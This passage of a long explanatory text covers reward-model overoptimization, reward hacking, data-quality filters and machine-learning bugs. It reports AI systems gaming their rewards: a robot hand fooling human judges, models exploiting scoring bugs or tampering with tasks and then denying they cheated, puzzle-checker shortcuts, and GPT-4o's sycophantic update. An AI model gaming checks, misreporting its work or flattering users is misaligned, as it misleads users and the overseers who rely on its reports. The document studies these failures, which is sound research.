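| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused the agent |

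Human judgments sometimes produced a better reward than the hand-written one. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, which helped an agent that rarely overtook by chance. For one walking robot, asking people to prefer clips where it stood upright worked better than a hand-written bonus for staying upright. In the game Qbert, however, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

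According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the learned reward for the backflip took under an hour of human time, while the team spent two hours writing one by hand. The handwritten reward multiplied backward rotation by a factor that depended on height, motor effort and backward movement. The robot learned to flip with it, but less elegantly than with the learned reward. The researchers judged both results themselves, so this rough comparison is more an illustration than a test.

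Developers later used the same method for chatbots, where people compare two answers to one prompt. They usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting version:

training reward = r(answer) − β × log(P_trained(answer) / P_start(answer))

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. For each answer, the trained model's probability of giving it is divided by the starting model's, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's answers. If the trained model is ten times as likely to give an answer, the logarithm is 2.3. A reward model learns from answers like the starting model's, so its scores become less trustworthy as the drift grows.

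### The robot hand and the endless rally

In another experiment, people judged from video whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp on the video. OpenAI fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

The reward model may have predicted people's choices correctly here, since the people were fooled. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The fix was simple because the researchers knew what a grasp looks like and could see which information the judges lacked. People who judge a long report or a complicated program may have no aid comparable to the white lines.

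When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong and collected all the human comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and it was not updated with judgments of the new behaviour. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped to prevent such failures. Developers who replace a formula with a reward model must therefore keep checking it as the agent changes.

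### A curve for overoptimization

*Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy score rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found formulas for it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with people would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

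One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its drift depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

This gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

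The number a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Each method has its own values. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula gives:

| d | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1.88 | 2.5 | 1.88 | 0 | −2.4 |

The slope is a − 2bd, so true reward peaks at d = a / 2b, or 5. It returns to the starting model's level at d = a / b, or 10, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than unoptimized ones. These values of a and b only illustrate the shape. Reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, while 60,000 answers give a d of 3.2. On the reinforcement learning curve, true reward returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, rather than twice.

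Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the results accurately. The values of a and b also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the team could predict the peak for different sizes. No earlier study of vision shortcuts or architecture search gave developers a comparable forecast of when a component would start to fail.

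The experiments also tested several possible safeguards:

- Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.
- A penalty on drift worked like stopping early. It raised the small model's score for a given amount of drift, but not the gold score. The team cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.
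- Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments should help. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. The team derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, is more optimistic about limiting drift. He describes a method that balances maximising the proxy reward against staying close to reference behaviour, and reports that it beat existing methods in realistic tasks. How developers measure and limit drift may therefore matter more than the experiments of 2022 suggested.

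### Why the curve turns down, and how well it travels

Part of the gap between the two scores is ordinary selection of noise. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high scores then selects for both:

share of the extra score that is real = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of each extra point of reward reflects a real improvement in quality. That slows the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because of answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

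The curve predicts when quality will fall but not how. The same a and b could describe a chatbot that becomes long-winded or one that becomes flattering, so developers have to read the answers to find out which. They also need an independent measure of quality to fit the curve, which in practice means new human judgments. The gold model can't reveal mistakes that people make themselves, such as the one with the robot hand.

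Model size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same drift, though the larger one gained less. But *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents suddenly exploited a faulty reward more. Two sizes are too few to settle the question. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models able to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

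*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by other researchers, extended the result to methods that train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. These methods showed the same failure, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too, with GPT-4's preferences used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

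Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons M and the permitted drift K:

best gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. In its simplest form, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the peak gain by only about 40%, and that developers should allow more drift only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not retrain a language model, so they don't test the formula under full reinforcement learning.

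### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks are an easily collected proxy, like engagement on social media. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

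As in a ranked feed, changing the weights on the reward signals can put a flattering answer ahead of an honest one, even if neither answer's score on any signal changes. Several updates that are each too small to reverse the order could still reverse it together.

Before the launch, OpenAI found no problems on its standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. The user test had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on users' immediate reactions.

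| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | It recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers also worked on related problems, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

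The exact cause remains uncertain. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, which is more detailed but still tentative, it wrote that the changes "may have played a part" in combination and that the memory feature made the problem worse in some cases. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. Because OpenAI had kept the old model, it could fix the problem quickly without knowing the exact cause, but users also lost whatever the update had improved. Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

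OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also acknowledged that it could not predict every issue.

### DeepSeek returns to rules

A few months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had largely avoided reward models when training a model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the reward for the first version, R1-Zero, which adds two written parts:

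reward = accuracy + format

For a mathematics problem, a rule compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code on prepared tests. The format reward checks that the model puts its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because, in its experience, language models learned to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models would take a lot of computation and complicate the process.

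The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training compared them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and the answers differ only in accuracy, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

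DeepSeek's written reward for R1-Zero did not cover language consistency or readability, and the model mixed languages within its reasoning and was hard to read. Language mixing was easy to describe, so DeepSeek could write a rule against it. For the full R1 model, it added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly reduced coding scores.

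DeepSeek still used reward models where it had no rule for judging answers. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by another DeepSeek model instead of people. The team balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not favour long ones. Even so, in one run the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek attributed this to biases in the reward model but did not identify them. It then used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, which, like early stopping, limited how long the model trained against them.

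### Passing the check without doing the task

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based rewards "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That is true when the rule compares the model's answer with a known number, at least if the model has to find the number itself. Checks on code and on longer tasks are easier to game. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models that exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the task to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models disavowed cheating, so they could apparently recognize that users would object. *Honesty Is a Race* adds that coding agents often exploit the tests when a task is impossible.

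A model can also game a check without touching the code. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve puzzles by stating a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the answer for each train. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the answers matched. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had been trained on checkable rewards, took this shortcut, unlike GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been trained that way. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the rewards caused the behaviour.

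*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides stronger evidence about cause. Its task was generated from executable rules, so the true reward of every answer was known exactly. The gold-model experiments also had a known reward, but it came from a network. The researchers built seven faulty checkers, each with an error at one stage. In every repeated run, training on one overly lenient checker produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. Models exploited a different lenient checker even more. All the models had 4 billion weights and were trained with the same method, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

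Models do not always learn to exploit faulty checks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to make models learn exploits in coding tasks, but the models learned them very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests that results vary partly because what a model learns on one prompt can suppress or amplify reward hacking on others.

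*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which random or incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. So even when the reward formula is correct, a rise in accuracy does not prove that a model learned from the correctness of its answers.

### Finding loopholes before and after training

Developers can search a written check for loopholes before training on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by fuzzing, a standard software technique that feeds a program many altered inputs. The method looks for faults such as a checker that accepts printed text as proof that code works. Developers can also search for bad answers that a reward model scores highly, but they often need people to decide whether those answers are bad. Written rewards therefore make it easier to identify a kind of failure in advance, provided that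 someone does the search, which OpenAI did not do for CoastRunners.

Gao and colleagues' curves predict when reward models will begin to fail in the laboratory. EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would exploit written checks while such exploits were still rare, but early in training its method underestimated the rates by orders of magnitude. An exploit may be a single trick that a model either finds or doesn't, which would make its timing harder to predict than a gradual decline.

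Written checks are also easier to repair once developers have found how a model exploits them. During training for the agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026), an agent put increasingly complex code into its actions, and the checker wrongly accepted them. Adding a style check stopped this and prevented further exploits in later experiments. However, the agent had exploited a learned part of the checker, a language model that judged whether actions met the softer requirements, so this example doesn't cleanly separate written checks from learned rewards.

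Detecting when a model has exploited its checker is often harder than correcting the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in its setting, even the complete training record doesn't help detect wrong answers that the checker accepted, because they receive the same high reward as right ones. The proposed fix adjusts training using some answers that people or another trusted source have labeled correct or incorrect. In simple simulated tasks, it reduced exploits and increased the share of correct answers.

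Other developers have added learned rewards to fix flaws in rule-based ones. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes systems that add a reward model, or a language model that checks whether an answer meets the request's intent. These additions require more memory and computation during training. They also bring back a component that the model being trained can exploit, and DeepSeek preferred rules because of that risk.

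Measured rates of cheating may now be falling. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan released a public tracker that compares how prone models are to reward hacking, according to *Reward-Hacking* (2026). The same month Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better repairs could explain lower rates, but comparing finished models can't show whether better checks, better reward models or some other change in training caused the drop.

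## Classifiers that choose training data, 2019 to 2026

A *quality filter* selects the documents a language model will be trained on. Most of the candidates come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains many menus, error messages and duplicated passages. Developers first cleaned it with hand-written rules and later added classifiers that learn from examples what to keep.

### The C4 rules and the word list

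In 2019 Colin Raffel and others at Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from one month of Common Crawl. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists the rules:

- Keep only lines that have at least three words and end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark.
- Remove lines that mention Javascript.
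- Remove pages with fewer than five sentences, with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.
- Remove pages that contain any word on a public list of obscene words.
- Keep one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once.
- Keep only pages that a language detector rates as at least 99% likely to be English.

The word list was public, but it came from another project, whose developers wanted to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene words. Eighteen months later, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list. The list had removed 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, reducing it from 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion. A single listed word removes a page, and a long page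 is more likely to contain one. If one word in 10,000 were on the list and these words were scattered at random, the rule would remove 4% of 400-word pages and 33% of 4,000-word pages.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among pages that mentioned an identity, those that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of these removed pages and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

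The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets labeled the dialect of each page. It may have treated some of the listed words as signs of a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap.

A reader could have guessed part of this from the list, which includes "sex" and so would catch some medical pages. The list didn't show how large the effect was, but researchers could measure it by switching off that one rule. *Dolma* (2024) describes similar tests on another collection, where C4's punctuation rule alone worked better than the full set of C4 rules.

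### GPT-3's classifier and its random draw

Learned filters appeared at about the same time as C4. *CCNet* (2019) ranked pages by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia could predict their text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish raw Common Crawl from reference texts (Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to). The classifier adds up a learned weight for each word and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

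OpenAI did not simply keep the pages with the highest scores. The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives this rule:

keep the page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with α = 9 exceeds 1 − score

Most draws from this distribution are close to zero and a few are large. In the software OpenAI used, the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−α, so:

chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

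| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |

The random draw lets in a few pages unlike the reference texts. OpenAI chose α so that the kept pages' scores would resemble those of the Reddit-linked pages. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes.

The amount the rule discards depends on the classifier's scores. *The Pile* (2021) reports that the same rule, used with a different classifier for another collection, kept 6% of the pages at α = 9 and 24% at α = 3.

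### Whose writing scored well

OpenAI did not release the classifier. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the description and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Their copy distinguished reference texts from raw web pages with 92% accuracy.

They expected articles from wealthy, educated and urban areas to score higher, because people from such places write much of the reference material. The results confirmed this. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

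- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of the local adults holding a college degree
- local homes worth twice as much
- four times as many students

These effects are modest, and the statistical model explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

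GPT-3's rule would magnify such gaps. A page that scores 0.51 instead of 0.50 is 6% more likely to be kept. If a food article scores 0.30 and an election article 0.65, their chances of being kept are 0.8% and 6.7%, an eightfold difference.

High classifier scores did not indicate accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in the classifier's scores between about 10,000 articles from reliable news outlets and 8,000 from unreliable ones. In essays from an English exam, the assigned question predicted the score much better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

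In these cases, outsiders predicted the bias by thinking about the reference texts, without needing to read the classifier's weights. Torralba and Efros predicted the boat classifier's reliance on water in much the same way.

### CLIP as a filter for images

Text attached to an image on the web often doesn't describe it. To find pairs that match, developers have used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers. They keep a pair if its lists point in similar directions. Developers used this method to build LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs. DataComp, a benchmark for image datasets, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

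Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied DataComp's version of the CLIP filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs. English texts passed 48% of the time, more often than texts in any other common language, as expected of a model trained on English. Texts with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than texts with other identity words. C4's list of banned words had a similar effect, but the CLIP filter doesn't use such a list.

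The team also examined about 11,000 images in which Amazon's software had found exactly one face. Before filtering, the software labelled 42% more of the faces male than female. Among the images that passed the filter, the difference was 64%, which implies that about 29% of the male images passed and 25% of the female ones. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter further reduces the share of a group that was already smaller.

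The pattern was not uniform. When the team grouped faces by race using CLIP's own representation, images in the Black group passed the filter most often, although the White group was far larger, and images in the Asian group passed least often. All these labels were software guesses, and some groups may appear more often on websites with poor image descriptions, so the audit measures what the filter removed, but the reasons are only partly known. CLIP may also carry its own shortcuts into every dataset it filters.

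### Filters in controlled comparisons

The audits did not test whether learned filters produce better language models. An early study that did, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021), applied a GPT-3-style filter at six levels of strictness and trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 40 gigabytes of text from each. As the filter discarded more text, the models' average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose and then fell.

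Gao, who later fitted the overoptimization curves for reward models, suspected that overoptimization also occurred here, with a very strict filter selecting pages that superficially resemble the reference texts, whether or not they are good. The evidence for this is that the share of pages resembling books held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of the pages, then dropped sharply.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), known as DCLM, set up a much larger comparison. Its developers fixed the model, the training recipe and the tests, so that only the data varied. Its main score rescales accuracy on 22 tasks:

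centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a question with four options, 40% accuracy becomes 20%. The baseline used the hand-written rules from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), and the other filters worked on pages that had already passed those rules. All the models in this table had about a billion weights.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules only | 27.5 |
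| Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier on a neural network's description of the page | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| How well a small language model predicts the page | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The winner, a fastText classifier, was one of the simplest. It learns a list of numbers for each word or short phrase, averages them over the page and applies a linear formula. An engineer can therefore calculate how much each word added to a page's score, though no one could review the whole vocabulary.

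The examples used to train the classifier mattered as much as the method. Models with 7 billion weights scored 37.5 when the classifier that chose their data had learned from a mix like GPT-3's reference texts. They scored 41.0 when its good examples were synthetic answers written for chat assistants and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%, so the point at which stricter filtering starts to hurt depends on the classifier.

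This filter discards nine of every ten pages that the hand-written rules accept. The full process reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. Replacing Common Crawl's own text extraction with a stricter hand-written program made a larger difference than the classifier, raising the score by at least 3.4 points in a separate test with models of about a billion weights.

Hugging Face chose the pages in its FineWeb-Edu dataset with a small classifier trained to imitate a language model's grades of sample pages for educational value. The DCLM team trained two models of 7 billion weights, one on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and one on the same amount of its own dataset. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 41.9 and the DCLM model 48.9. On MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, the FineWeb-Edu model got 37.3% of questions right and the DCLM model 50.8%.

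The DCLM team also deleted the MMLU questions and answer options it found in its training pages and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy did not fall, so memorized answers probably don't explain the gain, though the team did not measure how much results vary between training runs. It also found that a filter's agreement with people's judgments of quality did not predict how useful the filter was, so people who read a sample of the kept pages may approve a filter that produces a worse model.

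### What a high score measures

Researchers at Apple tested the usual explanation for these gains, that a classifier finds web pages resembling the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, began with the formula for an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and web pages:

score = share of reference / (share of reference + share of web)

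The classifier gives higher scores to pages that are unlike the ordinary web, as well as to pages that are like the reference set. For example, if tutorials make up 2% of the reference set and 4% of the web, they score 0.33. If worked proofs make up 0.5% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, they score 0.98, even though tutorials are four times as common in the reference set.

The team trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly strict selections of pages. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the selection became stricter. But for most reference sets, the models' ability to predict the reference text improved and then worsened. For two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selection predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

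In another experiment, the team built a "high-quality" set from the top 20% of web pages under a first classifier, then used it as the reference for a second classifier and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the resulting text reached 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on the "high-quality" set. The comparison shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped. It does not show that filtered web pages beat carefully edited text, because the "high-quality" set also consisted of filtered web pages.

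Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of quality. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text, because it learned more efficiently. Collections that differed in how many documents had scrambled words mostly passed this test, but collections sorted by classifier score did not. They concluded that classifier filters mainly remove bad pages and bring the training data closer to the benchmarks.

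### Filters trained on their effects

A filter can also learn directly from how its choices affect a model. *DataRater* (2025) describes a rater, a network that gives each training example a weight. As with learned optimizers, training has two loops. In the inner loop, language models train on the weighted examples. The outer loop measures their error on held-out text, calculates how a small change in the rater would have altered that error, and adjusts the rater to reduce it. The rater assigns weights instead of selecting examples because finding the best subset is computationally intractable even for linear models.

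In a demonstration, researchers corrupted text by varying amounts, and the rater learned to give the more corrupted sequences less weight. This is an easy case because corrupted text is clearly worse. For real pages, the result depends on the held-out text. By choosing that text, developers still decide what the model should be good at predicting, although they no longer pick examples of good writing. Using held-out text could also make a bias easier to correct. If it included school newspapers, for example, the rater could learn to give more weight to pages that help to predict them.

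Open projects in 2025 and 2026 mostly combined rules with simpler classifiers. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) relies on hand-written rules and a list of adult websites. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses DCLM's classifier and a second one trained partly on pages that a language model had rated as educational.

Some developers check these filters much more carefully than others. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports comparing three classifiers for an Arabic model on 52 hand-labelled examples. With so few examples, a classifier that got 80% right would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) rates language models as graders by how closely their rankings match people's, but DCLM's results suggest that this is a poor guide to a filter's usefulness. *Toward Cross-Lingual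 Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes testing filters more directly, by training a model with a billion weights on the data each filter selects and comparing benchmark results.

A filter that works in one language may not work in another. In French, filtering with a classifier trained on DCLM's examples improved the model, while filtering with one trained on FineWeb-Edu's data did no better than using unfiltered text, according to *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025).

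### Correcting a filter after training

If C4's list removes too many medical pages, an engineer can delete the word responsible. This restores exactly the pages that no other rule excludes. To correct a classifier, developers would change its examples, retrain it and score every page again. Retraining takes little compute, since DCLM's classifiers learned from about 400,000 documents. But the new scores reorder all the pages, and a filter that keeps a fixed 10% must drop a page for each one it readmits. Developers therefore have to check which pages the correction removed as well as which it restored. The 2026 cross-lingual project does some of this checking by reading the 20 samples that rise most in rank and the 20 that fall most when it switches classifiers.

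Replacing either kind of filter does not undo what the language model has already learned from the old selection. The largest GPT-3 model took about 130 times as much computation to train as the version with 1.3 billion weights, so developers have good reason to test a new filter on small models first. In DCLM, the scores of models with about a billion weights correlated strongly (0.956) with those of models with 7 billion. Developers who change the filter may not need to restart training. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* reports that a model first trained on unfiltered text, then briefly on filtered text, improved about as much as one trained on filtered text throughout.

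OpenAI wrote a program to delete text from GPT-3's training data that also appeared in its benchmarks, by searching for shared runs of 13 words. A bug made the program fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI discovered the bug when it analysed the overlap after training, and retraining the model would have cost too much. It left several benchmarks out of its results because almost all of their text was in the training data. The filter was hand-written code, so a readable filter can also fail unnoticed until the model is finished.

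Developers can check whom a filter excludes before they train a model. Dodge, Gururangan, Hong and their colleagues all measured this by running the filters on text or images. But the audit of GPT-3's filter appeared 20 months after the model's description. Outside researchers also found that thousands of images of child sexual abuse had passed LAION-5B's filters. The dataset went offline in December 2023, after developers had used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

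## Are deep learning bugs harder to find and fix than ordinary bugs?

The bug in OpenAI's overlap filter for GPT-3 was an *ML bug*, a fault in the code, configuration or data of a machine learning component, not in the ordinary software around it. Software engineers have counted and timed such bugs in open-source projects, and some have compared them directly with ordinary bugs.

### Changing anything changes everything

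In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning systems are unusually expensive to maintain. They compared the problem to technical debt, where a shortcut speeds up a release but makes later changes cost more. Their best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) give the example of an engineer changing one feature's default value from 0 to −1, which can drastically change the behaviour of the entire system.

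For example, if a linear model multiplies that feature by 0.5, the new default immediately lowers the score of every record missing that value by 0.5. Retraining can then change the other weights. Suppose a model receives the same measurement twice and gives each copy a weight of 1. If an engineer deletes one copy and retrains the model, the weight of the other rises to 2.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) attributes the problem to the lack of a design specification. Training adjusts all the weights together, so engineers can't confine a change to one part of the model. By contrast, an engineer who edited an entry in a phrase-based translator could find every affected sentence by searching for the phrase.

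*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) lists other risks that Sculley and colleagues described, including hidden feedback loops and "undeclared consumers", which are programs that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. For example, another team's program might delete any message that the model gives a spam score above 0.8. If the developers retrain the model and its scores rise slightly, the program starts deleting legitimate mail.

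The technical debt argument was based on experience at Google rather than measurement. If it holds generally, ML bugs should be harder to locate than ordinary bugs, take longer to fix, and return more often after a fix.

### The faults developers meet

For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 bug reports, code changes and questions from the code-hosting site GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Only 149 concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more faults. They sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings: the model's structure, its inputs, its training, the use of graphics processors (GPUs), and calls to the deep learning framework.

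They then asked 21 other developers which faults they had encountered and how much effort it took to identify and fix them. The table shows some of the answers.

| Kind of fault | Developers who had met it | Of those, rated the effort "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, such as wrong labels or too few examples | 95% | 78% |
| Training process, such as running out of memory | 68% | 54% |
| Hyperparameters | 86% | 44% |
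| Use of GPUs | 52% | 27% |
| Overall type or structure of the model | 81% | 19% |
| Wrong dimensions for a grid of numbers | 67% | 0% |

The faults that developers found hardest rarely appear in public bug records. Fourteen interview examples concerned a shortage of training data, but none of the examples from GitHub or Stack Overflow did. Wrong labels accounted for 12 interview examples and one from GitHub or Stack Overflow. Humbatova and colleagues point out that a developer can't usually solve such problems by posting a question or opening a bug report. Studies that rely on public records therefore probably underestimate how hard ML bugs are.

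Faults caused by wrong dimensions are easier to fix, probably because they often stop the program with an error message. Other faults let the program keep running. One interviewee had loaded image data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and said, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did."

*Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network whose accuracy stayed near 66%, though the software reported no error. Its last layer applied the softmax function to a single output. Softmax divides the exponential of each output by the sum of the exponentials of all outputs, so with only one output the result is always 1 and the network can't learn anything.

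Even a successful fix may not reveal the cause of a bug, because a fix that changes several things doesn't show which change was needed. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) classifies published fixes using the 92 types and gives such a fix several labels, for example when it changed both the last layer's function and the training objective.

### Ranking files by suspicion

*Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (Jahan, Shah and Rahman, 2024) tests four tools that take a bug report and rank the project's files by how likely they are to contain the bug. BugLocator mainly compares the words in the report with the words in each file. BLUiR compares the report with the names of classes, methods and variables. BLIA also uses error traces and the project's history, and DNNLOC adds a neural network.

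The researchers scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is highest when the faulty files come first. Suppose a bug involves two files, and a tool ranks five:

| Rank | Faulty? | Share of files so far that are faulty |
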